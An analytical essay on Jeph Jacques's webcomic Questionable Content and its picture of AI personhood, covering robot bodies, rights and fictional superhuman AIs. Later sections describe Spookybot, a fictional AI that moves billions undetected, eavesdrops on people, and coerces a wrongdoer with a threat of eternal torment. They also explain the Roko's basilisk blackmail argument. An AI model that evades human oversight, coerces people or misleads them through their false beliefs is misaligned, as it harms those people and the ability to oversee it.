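# Jeph Jacques's Questionable Content and its picture of AI personhood

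## Who is Jeph Jacques, and how did a comic about indie rock come to be about AI?

The cartoonist Jeph Jacques has written and drawn the webcomic *Questionable Content* since 1 August 2003. It follows a group of friends, most of them in their twenties, through dull jobs, break-ups and long conversations in a coffee shop in Northampton, Massachusetts. Some of the friends are AIs with robot bodies, opinions and bad habits, and the humans around them find this normal. Jacques lists the comic's subjects on its site as "friendship, romance, and robots", and for the first several years they were important in roughly that order.

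Jacques's early name for a small companion robot was AnthroPC, meaning a personal computer with a body and a mind of its own. In the story, "AI" is the broader term for any conscious artificial mind, whether it lives in a toy-sized robot or a space station. Because the comic has put such characters in front of readers daily for more than two decades, it works as a long fictional test of AI personhood, the idea that an artificial being's interests and choices count for their own sake.

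### From a newspaper's telephones to strip 5,968

Jacques took a degree in music, and in 2003 he was answering telephones at a local newspaper in Easthampton, near Northampton. The job gave him internet access and hours to fill, and he filled them with other people's webcomics. None that he saw dealt with indie rock, so he thought there might be room for one. The Daily Illini, a student newspaper that interviewed him in 2011, reports that he spent between a month and six weeks on characters and story before he posted the first four strips together. (Three years earlier he had remembered the number as six or ten.)

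He began with two strips a week, soon made it three, and went to every weekday in September 2004, when the newspaper job ended and the comic became his only source of income. The money came from advertising and merchandise. He would draw a character in a T-shirt with a joke on it and then sell the T-shirt. Later, readers also paid him through Patreon, a site for monthly contributions, where his average patron gave between one and two dollars a month in 2017. By 2008 he had lost interest in newspaper syndication because he did not want to give up editorial control, and this left him free to change the comic's subject without anyone's approval.

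Jacques moved to Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 2015, and the comic reached strip 5,000 in March 2023. In late April or early May 2026, hackers took its website offline, and Jacques posted new strips on his personal site. The old site was back by late June, but it initially lacked the strips posted during the outage. By 3 September it had caught up to strip 5,909. On 25 November the latest was strip 5,968, *In Her Clutches*, an average of one new strip per weekday since 3 September.

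### A depressed man and his robot

Questionable Content had a robot before it had nearly any of its other characters. Jacques told the Daily Illini that the comic was "just going to be about this kind of depressed guy and his robot". The guy is Marten Reed, an indie rock fan in a dead-end job, and the robot is Pintsize. In strip 1, according to Skiffy and Fanty's *Comics Review*, Marten comes home and talks to Pintsize about his day. The same review describes an AnthroPC, the kind of robot Pintsize is, as somewhere between a phone, a best friend and a pet that is much cleverer than its owner.

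Then Faye Whitaker arrived in strip 3, and Jacques found that he liked writing people. In ComicMix's *Jeph Jacques on ‘Questionable Content’*, an interview from July 2008, he estimated that Pintsize had been fading into the background for about four of the comic's five years, because relationships between humans interested him more than "robot jokes". The music jokes dwindled too. They dated the strips, since a band could release another album in the time it took to draw a few weeks of story, and readers complained that they had never heard of the bands. At conventions, perhaps 80 per cent of the sketches fans requested had included Pintsize, but later about the same share included Hannelore Ellicott-Chatham, an anxious neighbour with obsessive-compulsive disorder who first appears in strip 515.

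So the AI premise was fading for a while. It survived partly because Jacques could not bring himself to end the comic. He had planned to stop around strip 500, with Marten and Faye together, which would have made *Questionable Content* a romantic comedy with a rude robot as a minor character. But he kept putting off the ending, as he explained in Witt's *Jeph Jacques*, an interview for the Yale Record, a student humour magazine, and he eventually wrote the couple's big conversation so that they did not get together. After that, the comic had an ensemble cast and no planned ending.

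### Pintsize and Momo

Pintsize hoards pornography, gropes people and plays pranks, preferably on Faye. She or someone else usually retaliates by taking him apart, swapping his parts for other objects or stuffing him with bird seed (mentioned in strip 3,080). The violence is slapstick and he always recovers. Jacques told the Yale Record that his favourite of his own strips was one in which Pintsize brags that he is immortal, Faye shoves him off a table with the words "God is dead", and he shouts back that Nietzsche is dead. In the early years, Pintsize is also the one Marten thinks aloud to.

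Momo enters around strip 1,411 as the companion of Marigold Farmer, a recluse who plays *World of Warcraft* and rarely leaves her room. Jacques first drew Momo as a pink-haired chibi, the squat, large-headed style of Japanese cartoons, small enough for Marigold to carry. The fan-written Questionable Content Wiki, which gives strip numbers for most of its claims, calls her Marigold's best friend and describes her looking after Marigold from the start. When Marten and his then girlfriend Dora bring in Pintsize, who has botched rewiring himself, Momo persuades a reluctant Marigold to help (strip 1,413). She then helps Marigold make friends with Hannelore (1,440) and Marten (1,460). Later she worries about Marigold's meals, her sleep and the length of her gaming sessions.

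Pintsize and Momo are both computers that live in a human's home and, at least on paper, belong to that human, but they behave very differently. Pintsize does as he pleases, and Marten puts up with him. Momo looks after Marigold and fairly often overrules her, so it is not obvious which of them is in charge. Momo makes it harder to read Pintsize's personality as a malfunction played for laughs, because she is just as wilful as he is, but kind. A third AnthroPC, Hannelore's Winslow, looks like an oversized iPod and is so cautious that Pintsize cannot resist corrupting him. Both Pintsize and Momo later move into human-sized bodies.

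### Northampton, with talking satellites

The town around them is close to the real one. Jacques told ComicMix that he took almost all his outdoor backgrounds from photographs and used the actual street plan when it suited him. Coffee of Doom, the coffee shop where much of the action happens, is on a fictional street. The characters listen to the bands of the year in which Jacques draws them, but time passes more slowly in the story. In January 2012, more than eight years into the comic, he guessed that at least a couple of years had passed for the cast.

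Jacques adds to this setting a scooter that turns into a battle robot (strip 745), armed satellites that hold conversations (strip 665) and people who live permanently in orbit. Hannelore grew up on a space station that her father runs. Most of these elements disappear after a strip or two, and only the AIs stay. SF Encyclopedia's *Jacques, Jeph*, a reference entry last updated in 2021, describes the setting as an alternate-world Northampton where some AIs live in tablet-like boxes with little arms and legs, some in stylised robots, and some in close copies of the human form with pastel skin. By strip 5,002 Marten has left town for Cubetown, a research institute off the coast of Nova Scotia with a mixed human and AI staff, where his partner Claire has a senior post. Jacques himself had already settled in Nova Scotia.

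As early as 2005, Jacques wrote that readers often failed to notice that "the world in which QC takes place is considerably stranger than our own". This puzzled him, because he had expected the little talking robots to make it obvious.

### How AI arose, and why so little changed

For years Jacques kept most of the history of this world to himself. In *Jeph Jacques' Questionable Content*, a 2012 interview for the news site Bleeding Cool at a Chicago comics convention, he told Greg Baldino that he had always known the background but had left it out of the scripts. He added that he could not put anything into the comic without a complete explanation for it, if only in his own head. In a summary from about the same time, one critic wrote that robots became sentient "some time ago", which is about as precise a date as there is.

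Strip 3,376 does explain what an AI mind is. According to a reader's transcription, such a mind builds and organises itself, as an organic one does. It is emergent, meaning that it arises from many simple parts working together without anyone having laid out the whole. People in the story therefore understand it no better than they understand their own minds. They better understand the material it is made of, quantum spin states (a magnetic property of particles) in lattices of foamed nanocrystal, and can manipulate that material more freely than living tissue. The physics is decoration, but the claim about emergence matters more, because it means that nobody in the story could have specified in advance what Pintsize would be like, or prevented it.

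Fans have added a good deal to this. In May 2018, a data scientist who posts as AlliedToasters started a thread on the comic's forum, *On AI Identity in the QC-verse*, proposing that the AIs' personalities come from chance. Real neural networks start from random numbers, and two trained on the same data can still behave differently, so perhaps Momo and Pintsize differ for the same reason and no file sets their characters. Another member replied that new AIs seem to come out of a "creche" with personalities already distinct, which is why a matching service pairs them with compatible humans. They also imagined Jacques saying that nobody knows why. A third recalled a conversation in which May, an AI with a criminal record, suggests to Momo that AIs left alone on a server would probably never think about sex, and that they learn about it from having bodies and living among people who discuss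 it constantly.

May's remark, if the poster remembered it correctly, is part of the story. The random numbers are pure inference, and the creche and the matching service appear in the thread without strip numbers. All of this is weaker evidence than strip 3,376. Questionable Content Wiki's *Jeph Jacques* quotes Jacques as saying he doesn't mind when readers overanalyse the comic, though he thinks they are "wrong 99% of the time".

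Emergence does not explain why building thinking machines caused no upheaval in the comic's world, where people go on paying rent and making coffee. Jacques's comments on this point reflect his temperament more than a history of that world. When the Yale Record's interviewer observed that he had written what he knew, except with robots, he answered, "I wrote the world I prefer to live in." In a note to one strip, he remarked that the new century had failed to deliver jetpacks but had delivered wireless internet, which was much weirder when one thought about it. The second remark suggests a mechanism, since people stop noticing a strange technology once they use it every day, as had the readers who overlooked the talking robots in 2005. But that remark is about real life, and it falls short of a theory of why his fictional society stayed calm.

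### How AI came to the front

The comic's emphasis changed around strip 2,000. In strip 1,997 Marigold takes Momo to buy a human-sized body. In the 2,100s Hannelore brings Marten and Marigold to the space station where she grew up, and they meet Station, the AI that runs it. ComicsAlliance's *‘Questionable Content’ Moves Beyond Relationship Angst and into Science Fiction*, written while that story was still running, treats it as a new direction for a comic whose readers could easily forget it was set after the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence is supposed to overtake human intelligence. The six printed collections published by 2023 stop at strip 1,799, before this change.

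Jacques told Baldino that curiosity was one reason for it. Over the previous couple of years he had been thinking more about how robots and AIs would affect society, and they made a pleasant change from his human-centred stories. He also gave a practical reason, calling Momo's new body a turning point because a character who can move like a person fits into more scripts. The doll-sized Momo could nag and advise, but there were limits to what he could have her do in a scene with people three times her height.

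His claim to have known the background all along fits a little awkwardly with what he had told ComicMix four years earlier, when he used the robots for jokes and had begun to find the jokes boring. Both statements can be true, since he may well have had the world worked out in 2008 but seen no stories in it until he stopped thinking of the robots as a source of gags. He also told the Daily Illini that whatever he announces about the comic's future, the opposite is almost guaranteed to happen. The space-station story ran for about three months, and its length surprised him.

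One episode on the station shows how Jacques's handling of AI characters had changed. Station humiliates a female officer with an embarrassing photograph, then offers her company shares worth millions of dollars as an apology. Jacques had meant to end the story there, but according to ComicsAlliance he grew uncomfortable with that ending and added a scene in which the officer explains to Station that this was sexual harassment and gives the money back. In the early strips, when Pintsize misbehaved, somebody dismantled him and the joke was over, whereas the officer treats Station as a person who might understand the explanation and do better.

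Jacques told Baldino that the biggest single influence on his AIs was probably the Culture novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks. The books, published between 1987 and 2012, are about a spacefaring civilisation without poverty or money, where humanlike people and AIs are fellow citizens. The most powerful AIs, called Minds, run its ships and artificial worlds, and smaller ones, called drones, appear as companions, diplomats and nuisances. Jacques mainly borrowed Banks's tone. By his estimate, half the characters in the novels are AIs, and Banks is matter-of-fact about it, so they come across as "actual characters and not just weird bells-and-whistles". Jacques did not borrow the setting, with its limitless wealth, and Momo needs Marigold's money to get a new body.

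He mentioned two other writers more briefly. Isaac Asimov's robot books, which he counted among the classics, are mostly about machines whose built-in rules compel them to protect and obey people. Pintsize shows little sign of such rules. He thought William Gibson's *Idoru* (1996), about a rock star who means to marry a virtual celebrity, explored an artificial personality well, and the shop where Marigold buys Momo's new body is named after it.

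## What rights do the comic's AIs have, and what does a body mean to them?

AIs in *Questionable Content* can hold paid jobs, quit them, rent apartments, fall in love with humans and go to prison. Few can afford the body they need for most of this. Momo needed Marigold's money to get hers, and the question of who pays comes up again in many later AI stories.

AIs sell groceries, police the town, research optics and counsel other AIs. In *I don't quite get today's "Questionable Content" strip*, a Straight Dope message board thread active in early 2020, a reader recalled that the sales assistant at Idoru, the body shop, was a forklift and then the mind of a nuclear missile submarine before she moved into her present body. The same reader remembered an essay by Jacques, printed among the strips about Momo's purchase, which seemed to imply that a newly sentient AI chooses its own occupation and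 gets a body free. If so, any difficulty in getting a body would begin with the second one.

The legal status of the comic's AIs is unclear. When the comic had reached strip 3,745, Skiffy and Fanty's reviewer called AIs a feared and oppressed minority and AnthroPCs "explicitly property", although Station owned a small but very valuable share of the company that built it. Some readers had concluded years earlier, from questions asked by Clinton, a young man with a robotic hand, that the law had changed. They also noted Marten's remark that the change had made no difference to him and Pintsize. The reviewer may have been out of date. Momo, Winslow and Pintsize went on living with the same humans, so it is hard to tell from their daily lives whether anyone owned them.

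### Momo and Pintsize at human size

Momo buys a body in a storyline that begins in strip 1,997. Her first choice, a Mitsubishi, would have required Marigold to borrow $30,000, according to the Straight Dope thread. Momo then settled on a Sony that cost even more, and the price gave Marigold a nosebleed. Momo was in debt to Marigold, her best friend, for at least a while, but readers disagreed about how long. One thought Momo had been paying off the debt for some time, while another recalled that Marigold forgave it almost at once in exchange for a video game.

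As ComicsAlliance noted, the new chassis made Momo as tall as a human and eligible for work. Her mind hadn't changed, so the right to earn a living evidently depended on the body. Jacques called the change a turning point because he could use a human-sized Momo in more scripts, and her size also lets her take part in more of the town's life. It makes Marigold's ownership of her look worse, too. A doll-sized Momo resembled a toy or a pet, and some readers grew uneasy about the ownership only when she was about as tall as Marigold.

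Winslow later does the same. Diverse Tech Geek's *Comic review* suggests a practical motive, since a character who looks like an iPod will come to look dated.

Pintsize's move to a new body causes more trouble. For most of the comic he had groped people, and the worst that happened to him was being dismantled. In *a new questionable content (webcomic) thread open spoilers tho*, also on the Straight Dope board, one reader complained that he "routinely sexually harasses and assaults people" and that nobody would put up with a human man who did the same. Jacques eventually made the comparison unavoidable by having Pintsize buy a human-standard chassis. Pintsize realises that his friends will not accept from an adult-sized man what they had accepted from something they could kick across the room.

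Pintsize also finds that he has a new sense of propriety. TV Tropes' *Questionable Content Other Characters*, a fan-written catalogue of the cast, describes a scene in which he tries to make a crude remark about the breasts of Willow Dragonfang, who works at a taqueria. His propriety stops him partway through each euphemism, which gives him a minor existential crisis. Willow is delighted, joins the fragments into one word and adopts it. The change in him is only partial, as he is still talking about backsides in strip 4,750.

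He may simply have learned what other people will now tolerate, but the inhibition seems to come over him before anyone objects. That fits May's suggestion, as a forum member remembered it, that AIs get their ideas about sex from having bodies and living among people. Either way, he has gained something along with the restrictions, because his friends now expect him to know better, where they used to treat his behaviour as a fault in an appliance, to be fixed with a screwdriver.

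### May's parole body

May arrives in strip 2,491 as a hologram that only Dale, a gamer and later Marigold's boyfriend, can see through his augmented-reality glasses. She is part of a companion service trial, and he is the fifteenth person she has appeared to and the first to accept the licence agreement. An algorithm has put her in a maid's costume, probably because Dale likes anime, and she loathes it. In strip 2,502, according to the Questionable Content Wiki, readers learn that she is an inmate of Robot Jail for trying to steal $750 million to buy a fighter jet and live in it. The companion service therefore looks a lot like prison labour, and Dale does her a real favour by not reporting her attitude.

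May returns in strip 2,710, out of jail and in a cheap blue "Reformchassis" body. Dale lets her move in. A clothing shop turns her away because its manager does not hire robots (2,721), and she eventually finds work as a convenience-store cashier. The body causes her more trouble than the prejudice does. Her arm keeps falling off because of wear and tiny fractures, and in strip 3,168, on her way to retrieve it, she trips and slices off half the skin of her face. Her parole officer cannot help. She wears a paper bag over her head until Momo sends her to Faye and Bubbles, who work at an illegal fighting ring. They fit a new face in the wrong colour. May earns the money to pay them back and buy a matching one through a lewd arrangement with Pintsize (3,351).

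Jacques himself draws the comparison with prison and parole, since May is a convict with a parole officer. Disability is also an obvious comparison for a worker whose limbs come off, but the story's argument is about former prisoners. When Roko Basilisk, a former police officer who now works for an AI-rights nonprofit, learns how bad May's body is (4,021–4,023), she takes May on as a client despite her protests. The nonprofit arranges an inspection at a chassis shop and a meeting with the parole officer (4,028–4,031). A technician calls the body a "wreck", according to Questionable Content Wiki's *AI rights nonprofit*. Roko then asks the government for a better body for May, citing figures on reoffending, and is laughed at.

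With Winslow's help, Roko next reaches John Ellicott-Chatham, Hannelore's father, whom May calls "the god of AI". He takes the matter more seriously than Roko had hoped and writes back that he will propose a law giving every AI publicly funded body care. May must therefore wait indefinitely for the law. Her fury burns out the part that produces her voice. Faye and Bubbles plug her into an external speaker, but her body is so old that a replacement part is almost impossible to find.

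May had gone to jail for trying to steal the money for a body. Roko suggests a public fundraiser, which May had been reluctant to try (4,304–4,308). It raises the money, but May decides she does not deserve it until Momo persuades her otherwise (4,319–4,320). By strip 4,347 she has a new body, almost as tall as Bubbles, as she had requested.

### Bubbles and the empty room

Bubbles, a very large former combat robot, is the enforcer at an underground robot fighting ring when Faye meets her. Faye has found work there as a mechanic after being fired from the coffee shop for drinking on the job. Their story begins around strip 3,001. The robots fight for fun. According to the Questionable Content Wiki, one regular, Bartholomew Punchbot, has never won a bout and is cheerful about it. An AI's mind sits in a tough module that can move from one body to another, so the fighters risk little more than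 repair bills. That makes the ban on fighting puzzling. One reader in *I don't quite get today's "Questionable Content" strip* guessed that it exists less to protect AIs than to calm humans who fear the idea of AIs in combat. A legal ring later replaces the illegal one, so somebody in authority seems to have accepted that AIs like Punchbot can choose to risk damage to their own bodies.

The ring's owner, a robot called Corpse Witch, controls Bubbles by holding her memories hostage, and nobody asked Bubbles what she wanted done with her mind. Bubbles believes the memories are encrypted, and an AI far more powerful than either of them offers to unlock them. Emily, a human friend, enters a virtual model of Bubbles's mind, where a locked door represents the missing part. The room behind it is empty because Corpse Witch had deleted the memories. According to TV Tropes, she had replaced them with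 kill codes, but Bubbles still spares her.

Corpse Witch's crime has no close human equivalent. A human employer can threaten to withhold a worker's wages or passport, but Corpse Witch held Bubbles's memories, or said she did, and anyone with access to a mind stored as data can take memories from it. The strips still treat Bubbles as the same person after the loss. She is still shy, loyal and frightened by things that happened to her, although she cannot remember some of them. Her military career is part of the plot, so the comic itself makes the link with veterans' trauma.

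Afterwards Bubbles and Faye open Union Robotics, a legal repair shop, and Bubbles stops wearing her armour. A back rub in strip 3,733 stirs feelings that neither can ignore. Faye has previously dated only men, and Marten tells her in strip 3,736 that Bubbles may be the exception. They are a couple by strips 3,744 and 3,745. The Skiffy and Fanty review suggests that a companion robot might have a gender for its human's sake, but asks why a machine built for combat should be a woman. It leaves open whether gender is designed into AIs or grows out of living with people. A visitor writing a thesis on the post-Singularity world gives Bubbles an offensive lecture on human–AI relations and fails to notice that Bubbles resents it. Faye and Bubbles have an advantage over Marigold and the small Momo, because neither has ever owned the other and they run the shop together.

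### Roko, flattened

Roko starts out as a strait-laced police officer with a passion for bread. (Her full name, Roko Basilisk, is a joke about a thought experiment.) May sets off a crisis of conscience in her, and in strip 3,833 Roko decides to leave the force. Straight Dope readers thought she was leaving because of how former prisoners are treated. May tries to talk her out of it (3,834), then offers to help her find other work (3,842).

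The comic's institution for defending AI rights is a nonprofit with three tired staff on the third floor. Roko's interview there, in strip 3,884, is embarrassing for her interviewer. The organisation pays so little that everyone has a second job, and Beepatrice, the supervisor, tests sex toys in a factory. According to the Questionable Content Wiki, she never wanted to be in charge, took over only because the previous head walked out, and later persuades Roko to replace her (4,207–4,210).

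After Roko leaves the police, a huge, gentle and clumsy robot named Crushbot accidentally crushes her body. Her mind survives and reboots in virtual reality, where she hears that her friend Melon is sitting in the server room singing "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" to the tune of "Bohemian Rhapsody" to comfort her. This persuades her to get a new body quickly. She also has a therapist, Melon's sister Lemon, whose usual patients are the lonely AIs that run nuclear power stations.

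Crushbot's excellent liability insurance paid for a better replacement body than Roko could have bought herself, but Roko is miserable in it. TV Tropes describes episodes of dissociation, in which she feels cut off from herself, and an existential crisis that she has been slow to get over. Lemon successfully guides her through one episode with meditation and a vial of foul-smelling goo from a dumpster, on the theory that a strong smell brings a person back to the present.

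SF Encyclopedia's entry on Jacques mentions an unnamed AI with "identity dysphoria" in a new body after an absurd accident destroyed the old one. This is almost certainly Roko, since every detail matches. But "dysphoria" is the encyclopedia's word, and it suggests a comparison with gender transition that the known events support only loosely. Claire, one of the main human characters, is a trans woman, so Jacques could have had transition in mind. But people who transition generally seek a body that fits better. Roko lost one that fitted and wants to feel at home again, which is closer to the experience of amputation or a disfiguring injury.

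### Does the mind make the person?

On the comic's premises, an AI should remain the same person in a new body. The module holds personality and memory, and the body is replaceable. Beepatrice is already on her third (3,952). Nobody doubts that the AI in the new chassis is Roko, but Roko herself has trouble with the change, even though she has all her memories. Bubbles is surer of who she is, although she has lost many of her memories, and she still has her original body.

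Readers argued about this in May 2022, when Faye did careless work on Melon's face and quarrelled with Bubbles over it. In *Questionable Content XVIII* (2022), a thread on the Giant in the Playground forum, one reader suggested that Faye did not quite see AIs as "real people", and had seen their bodies taken apart and put back together so often that she underrated what a body could mean to its occupant. The same reader added that Bubbles's body was her only remaining link to a life she could not remember. Another reader blamed Jacques for changing the rules. In the fighting-ring days Faye welded and soldered, which suited her casual manner, but strip 4,792 shows Melon without her skin as a synthetic human with muscles and bones. Jacques had the couple apologise to each other within about a week, so he never tested either theory in the comic.

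The second reader has a point about the drawings, but the first explains the characters better. A fighter like Punchbot can treat his body as equipment because he expects to get it back. Roko's case suggests that an AI can survive the loss of its body in every sense a court would recognise and still suffer a serious injury that a new chassis does not repair. A law that protected only the module would not cover that injury.

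Readers disagree more sharply about money. In the Straight Dope thread, one side saw May as an ex-prisoner without health care and pointed out that AIs have no Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. The other side asked why a thief should get for free what honest AIs had to borrow for. Momo had needed a loan and Roko an insurance payout, and the thread's main sceptic could not think of any ordinary AI who had bought a humanlike body without help. This reader thought "Everyone gets a human-like body if they want one" was a sensible policy, but not a special scheme for felons. A defender compared May's request to asking for a car whose wheels stayed on, rather than a new car.

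Ellicott-Chatham's plan, set out in a letter later in the story, covers all AIs, which mostly meets the sceptic's objection. The letter also shows the harm in waiting for a fair system, since May loses her voice in the meantime. Her formal rights are little help. She can work, but her wages don't cover a body, and the state owes her nothing beyond a chassis that is falling apart.

Donations to a fundraiser got May a new body. According to the Questionable Content Wiki, which gives no strip number for the scene, she leaves the shop in it and soon propositions Sven Bianchi, a songwriter she has slept with before. He turns her down because he gave money to the fundraiser and can't work out whether that makes sleeping with her wrong.

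## Does the comic contain dangerous or superhuman AI?

Most AIs in *Questionable Content* are about as clever as the humans they live with. Momo explains that she uses nearly all her processing power to stay conscious and that she experiences time as a human does. But according to TV Tropes, the big AIs have minds too alien to translate into human terms, and human-level thinking is only a subroutine for them, a small program inside a much larger one. At least two of these big AIs are recurring characters, and no human in the story has much control over either.

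### Station and the submarine

Everyone aboard Hannelore's childhood home, a space station, presumably depends on its AI, Station, for air. He appears to people as a hologram and seems to be in love with Hannelore. Skiffy and Fanty's reviewer thinks the comic implies that his feelings for her are strong and that he quietly accepts she doesn't return them. Station copes with the disappointment, whereas a thriller would make a lovesick AI in charge of the airlocks the villain. He and another character, Tilly, later become a couple.

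His harassment of the female officer is a better test of him, because she could not punish him. Her explanation could only work if he cared that he had hurt her.

Leda, an Idoru sales assistant, once ran a nuclear missile submarine. Nobody deleted the launch codes from her memory when she moved into a civilian body, and her eyes glow red when she mentions this. The detail is a throwaway joke, but it puts her in much the same position as Station, because if the codes still work, the main safeguard is that she doesn't want to use them.

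### Spookybot

In strip 3,391, a pale figure with red eyes and a dark business suit appears from nowhere and offers to recover Bubbles's missing memories. The figure gives their name only as "a sympathetic party", but Jacques calls them Spookybot in his author's notes, and Faye soon does too. Alluding to the line about androids dreaming of electric sheep, Spookybot says, "We're what wakes them up screaming." They say "we" because they are one mind in several identical bodies.

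Faye threatens Spookybot, who replies that violence wouldn't work. Bubbles argues that Spookybot can be trusted, since anything that powerful could hurt her whenever it liked and would have no need to fake kindness or ask her permission. Spookybot points out that they might get some sick satisfaction from the pretence. This exposes a flaw in her argument, because a powerful being could have motives for deceit other than need.

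According to the Questionable Content Wiki, they can put humans to sleep with a touch, pull other AIs into a private void to talk, and move large sums through the world's banks without the authorities appearing to notice. While chatting with Roko, they give two billion dollars to charity (strip 4,036), then monitor the recipients' reactions as they come in (4,037). They have little regard for personal property, so the money may not have belonged to them.

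In strip 3,239, titled *Skynet Is Bullshit*, Bubbles says that an AI's consciousness does not spread across a network of processors. Skynet is the computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, and her claim sounds like a reason not to worry about one. In strip 4,041, Spookybot reveals that this is a misconception and that it works to their advantage. Spookybot takes pride in never lying, and TV Tropes finds no instance of them lying. But this honesty protects people less than it seems to, because Spookybot can benefit from everyone's false beliefs without saying anything false.

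After the visit to Bubbles's empty memory room, Spookybot confronts Corpse Witch (3,412–3,413). Because Bubbles has already spared her, Spookybot offers Corpse Witch a choice. She can turn herself in, confess and accept whatever sentence she gets, or spend eternity as Spookybot's plaything. Spookybot gives her a short sample of the second option without asking. They also break up the illegal fighting ring, set up the legal one under a robot named Jeremy, and help Roko's police investigation. This is vigilante justice with a good outcome, and the courts are involved only because Spookybot chooses to involve them.

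They admit to Roko that, with power like theirs, they can find ethics "a bit pointless". Yet they hold to one principle, that nobody must ever violate the sanctity of a mind, "not even for benevolent reasons". When Roko is miserable in her replacement body, they refuse for this reason to alter her mind so that it stops bothering her (3,923). The principle rules out one of the more plausible ways a kind superhuman AI could do terrible harm, which is to edit people until they are content.

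It is less clear what else the principle rules out. Spookybot recruited Emily to enter Bubbles's mind with tools Spookybot had ready. Bubbles had agreed to this, so consent may be what matters, but Corpse Witch did not consent to her sample. Perhaps Spookybot thinks that tormenting a mind leaves it intact and rewriting it does not, though Corpse Witch would probably not see the difference. The principle also does not cover money or privacy, and Spookybot eavesdrops on everyone for a long time.

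Their later appearances are mostly comic. They keep finding reasons to visit Roko, until she realises that they want to be friends and have never made a friend before. Melon greets them with "Yay! New friend!" and they adopt this as their name, Yay Newfriend (4,042). TV Tropes takes the name as a reference to the Culture novels, where fearsome AIs give themselves harmless-sounding names. They rent a recharging pod in Roko's building (4,183). They try out their terrifying face on Elliot, who works at a bakery, but he has just watched them play with his cat for twenty minutes and is only amused. When it emerges that they are two years old, a year or so younger than Momo, they blush and insist that AI ages don't compare with human ones.

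Spookybot admits to Aurelia, another new friend, that hiding from the world has left them terribly lonely. Through her and Roko, they learn to respect other people's privacy. This is difficult because they cannot switch off the senses that pick up footsteps in other flats and, through seismometers, whether anyone in the building is having sex. When Roko's nonprofit takes on a local firm, Spookybot offers to dig up dirt on it and is indignant when Roko says no. In his note, Jacques teases Spookybot for enjoying being told what to do.

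That refusal is about as close as anyone comes to controlling Spookybot, and Roko has only her good opinion of them to back it up. Spookybot can't have got their central principle from friendship, though, because they were already acting on it when they first met Bubbles and had no friends. Its origin is as mysterious as the rest of their past. When asked about their past, they say only that nobody wants to know.

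### The Director of Cubetown

Cubetown also has an AI in charge, the Director, who is a glowing, tentacled blob of jelly. Claire is the Director's deputy and runs the place from day to day. She called the organisation a "shambolic mess" when it first offered her the job. A reader in *Questionable Content XVIII* was harsher in February 2023, calling Cubetown a "hellhole" for anyone with mental health problems and complaining that the Director makes sex dolls out of goop and eats them on the spot. None of this threatens humanity. The reader was worried about what working there would be like, which is a fair concern about an institution whose human staff answer to a mind they can't understand.

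### Roko's basilisk

The comic's most direct reference to real arguments about dangerous AI is a character's name, which alludes to Roko's basilisk. A user called Roko posted this thought experiment on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and the future of AI. Know Your Meme dates the post to 23 July 2010.

The argument starts with a future AI that is vastly more intelligent than humans and otherwise benevolent. It would do so much good that it would want people in its past to have created it as soon as possible. It can't send them a message, but they can try to predict what it will do. If they conclude that it will punish everyone who knew it might exist and did nothing to help create it, they may help out of fear. That fear is reasonable only if the AI would carry out the punishment, so Roko argued that it would have an incentive to do so, drawing on decision theories in which an agent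 chooses as though its choice also determined what others had earlier predicted it would do.

Punishing someone who had never heard of the idea would be pointless, because the threat could not have influenced them. Only people who know the argument are in danger, so reading it is supposed to put the reader at risk. According to GreaterWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, the name comes from the legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

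Most people on LessWrong who commented on the argument rejected it. By the time the AI exists, everyone in its past has already helped or failed to help, and torturing them would not change that. The AI would therefore have no real reason to follow through, and people who see this have no reason to be afraid. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the site, added that according to his own decision theories rational agents ignore blackmail, which makes threatening them pointless. Some other future AI might also punish the people who did help. Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, has the same weakness, since there are many possible gods. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* examines how the thought experiment draws on religious arguments of this sort.

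The argument probably became famous because Yudkowsky tried to suppress it. He thought it might be an information hazard, meaning knowledge that harms those who have it. He removed the post and, according to the encyclopedia article *Roko's basilisk*, banned discussion of it on the site for five years. RationalWiki's entry *Roko's basilisk* quotes him as later calling the removal "a huge mistake". For months people referred to "the Forbidden Post". The present name dates from early 2011, and Google searches for it rose sharply only in late 2012. By September 2025 it was familiar enough that people joked about the name of Rocco Bassilico, an executive working on Meta's smart glasses.

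Jacques gave this name to his bread-loving police officer. In her first body she has ticklish feet, and she feels sick or faints when she sees a robot's detached limb. Unlike the AI in the thought experiment, which punishes people for failing to help it, the comic's Roko quits the police partly out of concern for former prisoners. Jacques does not seem to have explained the choice. He may have meant it only as a pun on a notorious internet scare, so the name is not good evidence of his views on the argument or on AI risk.

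Spookybot, who threatens eternal torment, is much closer to the basilisk. But the main objection to Roko's argument doesn't apply to their threat, because Corpse Witch is in front of them and can still change what she does next. The threat also concerns a wrong she has actually committed, and she can escape the torment by confessing.

### What keeps the powerful AIs in check?

Plenty of people in the comic do harm. Corpse Witch threatened to torture May, as readers recalled in *I don't quite get today's "Questionable Content" strip*, and Faye lost her job after punching her for it. Humans are casually violent towards AIs, too. Marigold was supposed to be repairing Pintsize's head, but crushed it when he grabbed her breasts. Some of the harm is well-intentioned. A hospital had to settle a lawsuit after one of its AIs used a severed head as a hand puppet to try to cheer up children with cancer.

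Courts, prisons and insurers deal with some of the danger from AI, but mainly when the AI is weak. The more dangerous an AI is, the less anyone else restrains it. May went to jail and Crushbot has a liability policy, while Spookybot moves billions around undetected. The prisons are themselves partly the work of AIs. TV Tropes' *A.I. Is a Crapshoot in Webcomics* attributes their harshness to early, influential AIs who wanted to reassure humans that machines would not get out of hand. May, whose arm falls off, suffers the effects of that harshness.

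A lot depends on the powerful AIs being kind, and the comic explains their kindness mostly with jokes. The first AI was friendly, just wanted to talk, and found dolphins creepy. Robots considered a war against humanity but put it off indefinitely when they realised that the winners would have to be in charge. The date of the Singularity is unclear, as one TV Tropes page puts it before the comic begins and another just before strip 1,777. Skiffy and Fanty's reviewer describes an AI far smarter than humans, "if no wiser", that fortunately likes them.

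If AI minds emerge without anyone designing them, some of the powerful ones ought to turn out as badly as Corpse Witch. Other webcomics have a rule for how their AIs turn out. In *Schlock Mercenary*, the wish to help living creatures is hardwired into every AI, and in *Genocide Man*, every AI eventually goes mad, the powerful ones soonest. *Questionable Content* has no such rule, yet it doesn't show a powerful AI that simply dislikes people.

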